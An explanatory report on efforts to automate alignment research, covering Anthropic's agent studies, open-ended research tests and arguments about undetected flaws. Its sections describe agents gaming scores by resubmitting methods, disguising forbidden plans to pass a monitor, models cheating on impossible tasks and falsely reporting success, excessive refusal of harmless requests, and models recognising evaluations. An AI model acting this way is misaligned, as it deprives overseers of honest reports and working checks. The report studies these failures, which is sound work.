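The April study used two small models to imitate a future problem. In August, Anthropic had agents train specific kinds of bad behaviour out of a model, which is closer to what its alignment researchers do now. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers ten of these behaviours, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), power seeking, and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). For each one, the researchers chose an open-weight model of two to seven billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

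Four agents began by surveying earlier research on the failure. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeated the same cycle:

1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier attempts, searches the web and chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method before it has any results, so that it can't change its explanation afterwards.
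3. Monitoring models read the code and reject it if it uses benchmark questions, copies the behaviour of a stronger model or differs from the paper.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others to see.

The score comes from three to five benchmarks for each failure. On each one, the program calculates how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method has closed:

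share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

It then combines these shares using the geometric mean. If a method closes 90%, 60% and 40% of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 60%. If it closes 90% and 60% on two but doesn't improve the third, its score is zero, although the ordinary average would be 50%. An agent therefore can't score well by improving only the easiest benchmark.

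When the researchers gave a team working on prompt injection only one benchmark, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but just 2% on a second one that the team had not used. It made the model worse on a third.

The researchers also used several tests that the agents could not optimise for. Each failure had a hidden benchmark that the operating system stopped the agents from accessing. Petri, an automated auditing tool, tested the trained models in conversations set in newly invented scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran these conversations and graded the models' behaviour. The researchers also tried the methods on larger models, and disqualified any method that clearly damaged general ability.

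According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and made behaviour safer in almost all the Petri audits. These results are better evidence than the April result of 0.97 because the agents never saw scores from the hidden tests.

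### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic compared the agents' methods with ideas from 28 human researchers, who had worked in technical AI safety for two and a half years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The researchers could spend up to eight hours on an idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and Anthropic's team implemented and tested them. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

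The agents saw a score after every attempt, but the people never saw how their ideas performed, so they could not improve them. This was a severe handicap because the overall score is zero if even one benchmark does not improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the checks on general ability. A researcher who saw such a result might have fixed the problem quickly.

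The agents also benefited from luck, since their reported result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of so many noisy scores tends to be too high. The hidden benchmark and the audits reduce the concern that the methods don't work at all, but they don't make the comparison with people fair.

The agents' lead over human researchers on deception looks much larger when averages are compared than when the best methods are. The agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while the methods from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal. The main idea of both methods was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would have without pressure.

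Anthropic's researchers see this as evidence for a division of labour rather than as a direct contest. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. The agents are cheap enough for this, since running one cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips it used for training.

A separate experiment compared 30 runs that started from one of the human proposals with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were similar. The agents still relied on human research. Every run began with a survey of published work, and the agents mostly refined what they found there. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

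### What the scores missed

As a side effect, the methods lowered scores on a test of how well a model follows instructions. Scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company would probably not accept such a loss in a product. The methods still passed the check on general ability because it used only 200 questions for this test, too few to reliably detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

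A model can also look safe by refusing requests. In a larger experiment, 12 agents spent a week reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their highest-scoring version reached 48 out of 100 on a combined safety score, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 failed for refusing too much. The researchers had added this check because they expected the problem, but in April they had no such check for the hacks they failed to predict.

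A higher benchmark score also didn't always mean better behaviour in the audits. For two failures, the researchers audited four methods from different places on each leaderboard. Petri's scale runs from 1 (safest) to 10. On deception, the original model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, and the winning method scored 5.7. The winner had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but moved the audit score only about 28% of the way from 7.5 to 1.

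On prompt injection, the winner did much better, reducing the audit score from 8.7 to 2.1. But even there, a method from the middle of the leaderboard had already reached 2.5. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks may stop being informative once a model does fairly well on them, or that such small models may not be able to behave much more safely. Further gains may also have been too small to detect with only four methods per failure.

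The agents sometimes cheated. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents used training data that imitated the benchmarks, disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer, or did both. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none was included in the reported results.

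GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 also relied on lucky repeats in Epoch AI's test of capabilities research, so this weakness is not limited to alignment work. The true rate of cheating could be higher than 2.4%, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of them, since Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not do so.

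### A weaker model trains a stronger one

In most of the August study, a powerful model trained much weaker ones. If AI is going to align its successors, weaker models will have to train stronger ones. Anthropic therefore asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat stronger model. This version had some initial training on alignment-related data, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training.

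Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8, after all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

This is the closest either study comes to the plan that Leike and OpenAI described, and the result is encouraging. But the two models were close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the result is little evidence about whether a model could align a much more capable one. A long chain of small steps might make that possible, though each model in the chain would have to be trustworthy enough to train the next.

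The 65% is also less reliable than the results on the small models. Petri was an independent test in those experiments, but here Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so a new audit might give a lower figure. Anthropic calls the winning solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The comparison favors Sonnet 5, because production training has to address many more problems than these ten, including political bias. The researchers also did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

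### How large the gap is on scored work

There is little sign that AI is worse at alignment research than at capabilities research when both can be scored. The August study resembles PostTrainBench, in which agents trained small models to do better at subjects such as mathematics and coding. In both, an agent gets a small model, some benchmarks and limited time on a chip. The agent's work is much the same whether the benchmark measures mathematics or sycophancy. This supports Cotton-Barratt's prediction that AI would become capable of empirical alignment research and capabilities research at about the same time.

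The agents beat human researchers in Anthropic's alignment studies and fell far short of a human discovery in Epoch AI's InnovationEval. These results don't show that AI is already better at alignment than at capabilities research, because the human standards were very different. Epoch AI chose a successful, published method that the agents had never seen. Anthropic used older methods that two people had tuned for a week, and ideas that their inventors never got to test. To compare the two abilities properly, researchers would have to give the same agents alignment and capabilities problems with equally strong human results to beat.

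Even if AI systems were equally good at scored tasks in both fields, the fields would not speed up equally, because somebody has to create the scores. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to shift from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. In the August study, people inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand before accepting each benchmark. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) found that people still play a pivotal role in creating benchmarks, especially in thinking of ideas for them. If this work does not get faster, it will limit how much the whole field can speed up.

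Anthropic's researchers expect three problems if AI takes over alignment training. The first is that some failures may have no benchmark to score against. A failure may be too new or too rare for anyone to have built one, or so minor in today's models that nobody has bothered, but it could become dangerous in a stronger model. The researchers suggest training a model to predict such failures. The model could study one generation of AI, predict how the next would misbehave, and learn from what happened. They also suggest having AI turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Neither approach would help with a failure that first appeared in a system too dangerous to learn from.

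They also worry about automated researchers that cheat more skilfully. The agents in the August study were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent more determined to get a high score might tamper with the scoring program or report only its successful runs. The researchers propose having agents develop stronger safeguards against this, and training them to reason in ways that are easier to monitor. Even an honest agent could produce convincing but mistaken results on work that people can't judge reliably. This is the main concern of Bowkis and colleagues, and neither study tested it.

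The remaining problem is that alignment experiments may be slow, which the researchers warn could let capabilities advance faster than alignment. Agents could try well over a hundred methods for each failure because every attempt needed only 30 minutes of training and a short test. More serious failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days. Five agents can complete 150 half-hour training runs in 15 hours, but if researchers had to watch each trained model for three days, the same search would take 90 days. The researchers suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones. That model would have to learn from the results of long experiments, and so far there are few.

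## How AI systems do on research that needs judgement

AI agents seem about as good at alignment research as at capabilities research when a program can score the results. If they are still worse at alignment research overall, they might be especially bad at the subject, or they might be bad at any research that a program can't score, which would affect alignment more because more of its research is of that kind. If the second explanation is right, agents should also do badly at open-ended research that has little to do with alignment.

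### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a mid-2026 test in which a team led by researchers at Princeton University gave agents two open-ended questions. Each was the central question of a paper that other researchers had written but not yet published, so the agents couldn't find the answer online. An agent tried to answer each question and write its own paper. An author of the original paper, who had already spent months on the question, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

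One question, from the UK's AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well developers can control those personas, which matters for alignment. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design a detector that would warn when new data differed too much from the data behind the model's predictions.

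Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, web access, computing power for experiments and $3,000 to spend on AI models. The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators on the study predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

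The graders rejected both papers. David Africa of the AI Security Institute gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto gave the other 1 out of 6. Africa called the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. Nguyen's main objection was that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could, which Nguyen called "a huge leap". Both graders found the writing very hard to follow, and neither thought the paper added much to earlier work.

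The agents started with good ideas, which both graders said resembled their own early approaches, but gave up on them too soon. The agent studying personas planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours and settled on one after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, mostly after small experiments on artificial data. Weak tests like these often miss real effects. If one of six ideas is right but a quick test has only a 30% chance of showing it, the agent will probably reject it. The agents also tried their most ambitious ideas first, so they were left with the least interesting ones.

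Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. But the reviewer listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent started again, although both had more than half of their AI model budget left at the end. It isn't clear how good the AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

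Agents exaggerated their results in Epoch AI's InnovationEval, but the Princeton-led team found no significant cheating of that kind. The agents it studied reported negative results and dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, so dishonesty doesn't explain their poor papers.

Two questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement by AI is imminent, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. To check whether the model or software caused the poor results, the researchers repeated the Toronto question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a real dataset, but it also ran weak experiments and contributed nothing new. The researchers could not test Anthropic's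 strongest model, and more capable models have come out since.

### Designing new evaluations

In one of the judgement tasks in METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff rated the designs. This is close to choosing what to measure, which Cotton-Barratt expects people to keep doing after AI has automated the rest of empirical alignment research.

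Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's employees didn't consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also says that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now perform "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These claims seem to conflict, but both can be true if a design could pass METR's bar without being one its staff would want to use. The summary doesn't define the bar or give the number of designs or raters.

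Other tests by METR found a similar weakness. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task and found that it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. The same model solved some difficult software tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve. By September, Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks that a program can check, though METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

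METR has no equivalent of the time horizon for work that people have to rate, so it is hard to say whether AI systems' judgement is improving more slowly than their engineering. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Judging philosophical arguments

In another of METR's November tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The news summary doesn't give the size of the gap. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, since it had used that dataset to test Claude Opus 5.5 two months earlier (METR, 2026).

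*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a model reads a short argument and a critique of it, then rates the critique from 0 to 1 on measures such as how central a point it attacks and how successful the attack is. The dataset has 951 critiques, all rated by human experts, on subjects including ethics, the philosophy of mind and AI safety. Nobody knows the right answer to most of the underlying questions, but Cooper and colleagues argue that people can agree more easily on whether an objection is good than on whether the conclusion it attacks is true.

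One argument in the dataset is meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, its second is that all of her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because that premise is only about what somebody believes. The moral claim enters with the second premise, which implies that Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs are true. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave the critique an overall score of 0, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9 and called it excellent.

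To measure such errors, Cooper and colleagues take the absolute difference between the model's rating and the human's on each measure and combine the differences. For any critique that the human rater finds reasonably clear,

loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × irrelevant material + 0.05 × focus on one issue

where each name stands for the difference on that measure. Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on centrality times strength, and 1 on correctness, so its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73.

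That was one of its worst errors. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld had rated, GPT-5, the best model tested, had an average loss of 0.208 against Cooper's first ratings, about 50% higher than Oesterheld's 0.139. Cooper and Oesterheld built the dataset together, so some of their agreement may reflect a shared outlook, but two other raters were also closer to Cooper than GPT-5 was.

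More capable models generally did better. Across almost the whole dataset, GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.211, compared with 0.365 for the older GPT-4o. This suggests that some general ability carries over to judging arguments, which fits the view that research skills improve together.

However, letting models reason at length before answering made little difference. Cooper and colleagues also measured how often models ranked two critiques in the wrong order, giving more weight to worse errors. Extended reasoning reduced this error from 0.090 to 0.086 for Claude Opus 4.1 and raised it from 0.098 to 0.112 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Their best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and that the training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. If so, models are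 weak on conceptual questions because they lack feedback on them. Cooper and colleagues didn't test that explanation, and all their models date from 2025 or earlier.

Rating other people's objections is also only a small part of conceptual research. A model could learn to recognise good objections and still be unable to think of one or decide which questions deserve attention.

### Finding the right question

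David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, had argued a few months earlier that this last skill is what alignment research lacks most. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), Africa divides research into four kinds of work and forecasts how soon AI will take over each.

| Kind of work | Example in alignment | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-specified technical work | Running a set of tests on a new model | Almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months |
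| Open-ended technical work | Designing a test for sycophancy | Agents could do much of the empirical part by mid-2027 |
| Formalisation | Defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to test for it | About a twofold speedup, with no big jump within 18 months |
| Strategic judgement | Deciding which research directions matter | Probably the last to be automated |

Formalisation means turning a vague concern into a precise question that somebody can work on. Deceptive alignment, for example, is roughly the idea that a model might behave well in training to hide different aims. Before researchers can test for it, they have to decide what would count as an instance, and a bad definition could produce a test that measures something else. Africa thinks that AI can already help by suggesting twenty possible definitions, but that a person still has to judge which one captures the original concern.

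He considers this the main bottleneck in most of his team's work, and writes that in three of its five research agendas the team explicitly says it hasn't found the right precise questions. As AI makes experiments cheaper, he expects people who can choose good directions to become more valuable, so he would stop funding alignment projects mainly for their ability to run experiments.

This bottleneck could lead AI to speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, even if it is equally bad at formalisation in both fields. As an invented example, suppose AI makes formalisation twice as fast and the rest of the work ten times as fast. An alignment project that spends half its time on formalisation would then take 30% of the original time, so it would go about 3.3 times as fast. A capabilities project that spends only a tenth of its time on formalisation would take 14% of the original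 time and go about seven times as fast.

Africa admits that the quantitative evidence on formalisation is thin and asks readers to tell him about good benchmarks. He relies mostly on conversations with researchers and on the fact that nobody claims to have automated this work. The Princeton-led study fits his forecast, since the agents could do the engineering but couldn't find a question worth answering once their first ideas had failed. But the study isn't fully independent support, because he helped set up one of its two tests and graded the result.

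METR's results are harder to reconcile with the forecast. Models went from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year, which is fast progress on a task that involves deciding what to measure. But Africa counts designing a test for a known behaviour as open-ended technical work, which he expected to improve quickly. Models would challenge his view of formalisation only if they started with a vague worry and worked out what the test should be about.

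He also describes ways he could be wrong. Taste may just be reasoning and search, in which case it could improve suddenly when general reasoning does. Better tools for deriving testable predictions from a definition would let researchers discard bad definitions quickly. Strategic judgement might also matter less than he thinks if, as Carlsmith hopes, people can assess an AI system's safety by combining several independent lines of evidence.

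### Subject or feedback

The evidence so far fits the second explanation better. Agents do well at alignment work when a program scores it, but when nobody can give them a score to improve, they do badly on both a question about language models' personas and one about tables of data. The paper closer to alignment got the higher mark, though a one-point difference between two graders means very little.

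Agents can fail even when they have a score to improve, as the agents in InnovationEval did. Trial and error works best when small changes lead steadily towards a good solution. An agent that first has to find a new idea may get no useful feedback until it finds one. Weak judgement therefore hinders capabilities research too, though nobody knows how much. The Princeton-led researchers say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than on raising well-defined scores.

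Alignment research probably depends more on judgement, for the reasons that Africa and Bowkis and colleagues give. Later results are also less likely to correct its mistakes. The agent in the Toronto test concluded that no internal signal could work, and if that was wrong, someone can prove it by building a detector that uses one. An agent doing alignment research could make the same leap if it looked for a hidden goal in six ways, found nothing and concluded that the model had none. If that was wrong, the first clear evidence might be the model acting on its goal.

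A direct comparison would have to vary the field and the feedback separately. The same agents, along with human researchers, would attempt both scored and open-ended problems in each field, with equal budgets. Graders wouldn't know which papers came from AI. None of the studies by METR, Epoch AI, Anthropic or the Princeton-led team was designed this way.

Such a study would be expensive but feasible. If marks within each field typically vary by about one point on the six-point scale, researchers would need about 16 open-ended questions per field for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference between the fields. The agents' 32 attempts would cost $96,000 in model use, at $3,000 each. Experiments, human participants and graders would add to that, and graders may need days for each paper. For alignment questions whose answers are unsafe to verify, the marks would still reflect only experts'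 opinions of the work.

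## How flawed alignment research could pass unnoticed

When nobody can safely test an alignment method, people have to decide whether to trust it by judging the research behind it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this judgement could be so wrong that a company deploys a dangerous AI system while sincerely believing it is safe, even if none of the AI agents doing the research were scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with automated alignment research that seems to succeed but contains serious errors that nobody notices. Scheming systems could make this worse by doing poor work on purpose, but the argument doesn't depend on that. If people and agents instead never found a way to align the next system, the company would know that the research had failed and could stop.

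### How each generation helps assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues model AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. Many copies of the current agent, Agent N, work with human researchers to align Agent N+1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, using all the evidence to estimate how likely Agent N+1 is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The hope is that each step is small enough for the current agents to handle the new problems it brings.

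An overall safety assessment can be a formal argument, a risk report or one person's judgement. It has to be calibrated as well as reassuring, so if a company assigns each of a hundred systems a 1% chance of scheming, about one should turn out to be scheming. If Agent N+1 is going to do alignment research itself, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2.

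Small risks add up over a sequence of assessments. If each assessment had a 2% chance of clearing a misaligned system, and these chances were independent, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one of ten assessments would clear one. That system would then help assess its successor.

At first, people would make most of the difficult judgements, such as whether the tests covered enough situations and whether laboratory results would hold elsewhere. Later, agents would propose new measurements and lines of research, and write more of the assessments. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body reviewing work it has paid for. The assessments might look familiar at first but gradually come to rely on concepts that people don't know.

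### Errors in individual results

Researchers can make errors when they decide what an alignment proxy, such as an honesty test, implies about alignment itself. Suppose a team trusts honesty tests too much and gives high marks to papers that treat a good score as proof of honesty. An agent trained on those marks will learn to write such papers, and the team will approve them without catching the error, because the agent learned it from the team.

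In Anthropic's April study, people chose the measure of success, and the agents only tried to score higher on it. Once agents invent the measures too, a hidden flaw in a measure will affect all the research that tries to improve scores on it.

A method can also fix one problem while making another worse. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way however a user frames a question, which can reduce flattery. But *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* cites evidence that it can also reinforce misaligned tendencies the model already has. A researcher who measured only flattery would report a success. To catch such side effects when it had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of Opus 4.8, Anthropic measured all ten alignment failures together and rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. This check doesn't cover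 side effects outside those ten.

Many of today's AI errors are easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The cheating was obvious because the developers knew the tasks had no honest solution. The misleading write-ups in InnovationEval took more work to expose, but Epoch AI could check them against the agents' transcripts and a known discovery. If an agent misjudges what an honesty test implies about a future system, reviewers will have nothing similar to check its answer against.

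### Why AI's errors may be harder to spot

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect that errors will be harder to spot in research done by AI than in research done by humans. The first is optimisation pressure. Training on reviewers' feedback removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss.

Suppose reviewers catch nine of the ten statistical mistakes in an agent's first hundred papers, but only two of the ten unjustified generalisations. If training reduces each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next hundred papers will contain one statistical mistake and eight unjustified generalisations. Equally skilled reviewers will catch about 2.5 of these nine errors, compared with 11 of the original 20. The research has improved, because missed errors have fallen from 9 to 6.5. But caught errors have fallen much more steeply, so the reviewers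 may think the research has improved far more than it has. Training could even make the research worse if the agent learned to present bad generalisations more persuasively.

AI agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model being tested could see the name and realise it was being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not check for it. Models can also recognise an author from subtle features of a text, so they could recognise a test from wording that looks normal to people.

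Results from AI agents are also likely to be more closely correlated than results from human teams. Two human teams with different backgrounds might disagree about an experiment, which would prompt somebody to look into it. Copies of the same agent have the same weights and training data, so if the model that scored their work in training was biased towards one kind of evidence, they would probably all share that bias.

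The amount of research could itself let flaws pass unnoticed. In Anthropic's August study, the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so each one came with a short paper. Reading those papers for half an hour each would take one person about 20 working weeks. The number of pairs of papers that might share a mistaken assumption grows even faster than the number of papers, from 45 pairs among ten papers to almost 500,000 among a thousand.

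Finally, people may be unable to follow some of the arguments. An agent might recommend a training method because of a pattern it learned from an enormous amount of data but could not explain in familiar terms. Reviewers could check whether the agent's earlier predictions came true, but they could not look for a mistake in its reasoning.

Human research contains errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They argue that AI's errors would be harder to find, but they offer no measurements to support this, and some differences make AI research easier to check. In the August study, agents had to commit to a description of each method before they saw its results. A company can also record everything an agent does, or plant errors in its work to see whether reviewers find them. It would be much harder to study human researchers so closely.

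Comparing automated alignment research with human research gives good reason not to assume that the human research is reliable, but it doesn't make an automated assessment any more trustworthy. If human researchers would also have missed a flaw that the automated assessment missed, the company should distrust both.

### Ten tests with a shared flaw

Even if every individual result is correct, researchers can go wrong when they combine them. Suppose a company runs ten tests on a new system, and each test misses a misaligned system 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is

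0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about six in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that the tests share a flaw that makes all ten useless. The chance that they all miss a misaligned system becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.000006 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5%. Checking the tests one at a time would hardly reveal the difference, since the possible flaw raises each test's miss rate only from 30% to 33.5%.

To turn this into a safety assessment, the company needs an estimate of how likely the system was to be misaligned before the tests. Suppose that is 20%, and that an aligned system always passes. If *m* is the chance that all ten tests miss a misaligned system, Bayes' rule gives

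chance of misalignment after ten passes = 0.2*m* ÷ (0.2*m* + 0.8).

The answer is about 1.5 in a million if the tests are independent, but about 1.2%, or more than 8,000 times as high, if there is a 5% chance of a shared flaw. The table shows how much the answer depends on that chance.

| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance that all ten tests miss a misaligned system | Chance that a system passing all ten is misaligned |
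|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0006% | 0.00015% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 5% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 4.8% |

Once the company has run ten tests, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the possible shared flaw. Ten more tests with the same flaw would barely reduce the risk, but one more test without it would reduce the risk from 1.2% to about 0.4%, even if that test also missed 30% of misaligned systems. To choose such a test, though, the company has to know what the shared flaw might be.

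The system may be able to tell when people are testing it, and might then behave well in every test, however different the tests looked. Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, reports signs that models are getting better at recognising evaluations.

Many results could also depend on the same mistaken theory. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the persona selection model, which explains an AI system's behaviour by the character it has learned to play. If that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions could be wrong too. Similarly, if a system gained a new ability, such as influencing its own training, every result that assumed it lacked that ability would become unreliable at once.

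People know some of these connections, such as when two papers use the same technique. Others are harder to find, and a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear connected. Safety engineers have methods for mapping such dependencies, but somebody still has to estimate the probabilities. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify it, but if an agent picked them, people would have to trust its judgement about which papers mattered.

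### How often AI reviewers make the same mistakes

A company could use a different AI model to check its agents' research. This helps only to the extent that the second model makes different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. Among 71 models tested on one set of four-option multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different developers and designs. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

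*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Harder questions made the mistakes only slightly more similar, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. If the trend continues, AI reviewers will become less independent of one another as people come to rely on them more.

Using models from different families may not help much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If one accepts a share *p* of false claims and the other a share *q*, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors, then

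chance that both accept a false claim = *pq* + *ρ* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of them. Gorbett and colleagues measured average error correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between them, using one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity. At those correlations, both models would accept about 9.8% of false claims if they were from the same family and about 8.2% if they were from different ones. The measured rate of shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% between them. With another method, the rate was slightly higher between families than within them. A more accurate reviewer can therefore be more useful than one from a different family.

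Researchers tested a way to find errors that two models share when the right answers are unknown. They asked both models about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, the method misses the error, because their answers are as consistent as those of two models that are right. Up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and the method could prove only part of this error.

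Adding more reviewers has a similar limitation. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading AI judges provided only about as much independent information as two.

These experiments mostly used questions with known answers, so they can't show how often AI reviewers would miss the same flaw in alignment research. They also don't show that human reviewers would do better. The closest comparison with people that Kim and colleagues mention is Wenger and Kenett (2025), who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Together, the findings are good evidence against treating agreement among AI models as several independent checks.

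### Wentworth's argument

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that plausible but wrong research is a bigger danger than scheming by early AI systems. He thinks 2–20% is a sensible estimate of the chance that an early system schemes successfully, but that most of the risk comes from the stronger systems that follow.

In his main scenario, a company builds AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team uses it to work out how to align superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but isn't good. The team has only worked on current systems and can't safely verify the solution, but it believes the problem is solved. The company therefore applies the solution and lets AI improve itself more quickly. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, it is too late to fix.

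Wentworth describes several ways sensible precautions could fail. A team might ask the AI to criticise its own proposal, but it is easier to find arguments that will satisfy a particular group of researchers than to solve the problem. A test designed to distinguish real progress from slop might measure something else. A sycophantic AI might invent clever reasons why the team's favourite ideas will work. Even if the team finds a good solution, a large organisation might implement a simplified version that doesn't work.

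He doesn't think a gradual sequence of AI generations avoids the problem. Each generation has to be safe and also get the next one to do useful alignment research, all the way to superintelligence.

A commenter suggested testing the AI on problems whose solutions are easier to check, such as old puzzles in physics or biology. If it could solve those, people would have more reason to trust its alignment research. Wentworth replied that the same AI could make real breakthroughs in those fields and still produce slop in alignment. When evaluators can't check answers properly, training rewards answers that appeal to their biases, and these can score higher than good ones.

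The results so far partly support Wentworth. Agents have done well on alignment tasks with scores and badly on open-ended research, but experts could tell that the open-ended work was poor. His scenario requires future agents to make mistakes that experts can't recognise. Flawed work could also pass unnoticed if agents produced so much research that experts no longer had time to read it carefully.

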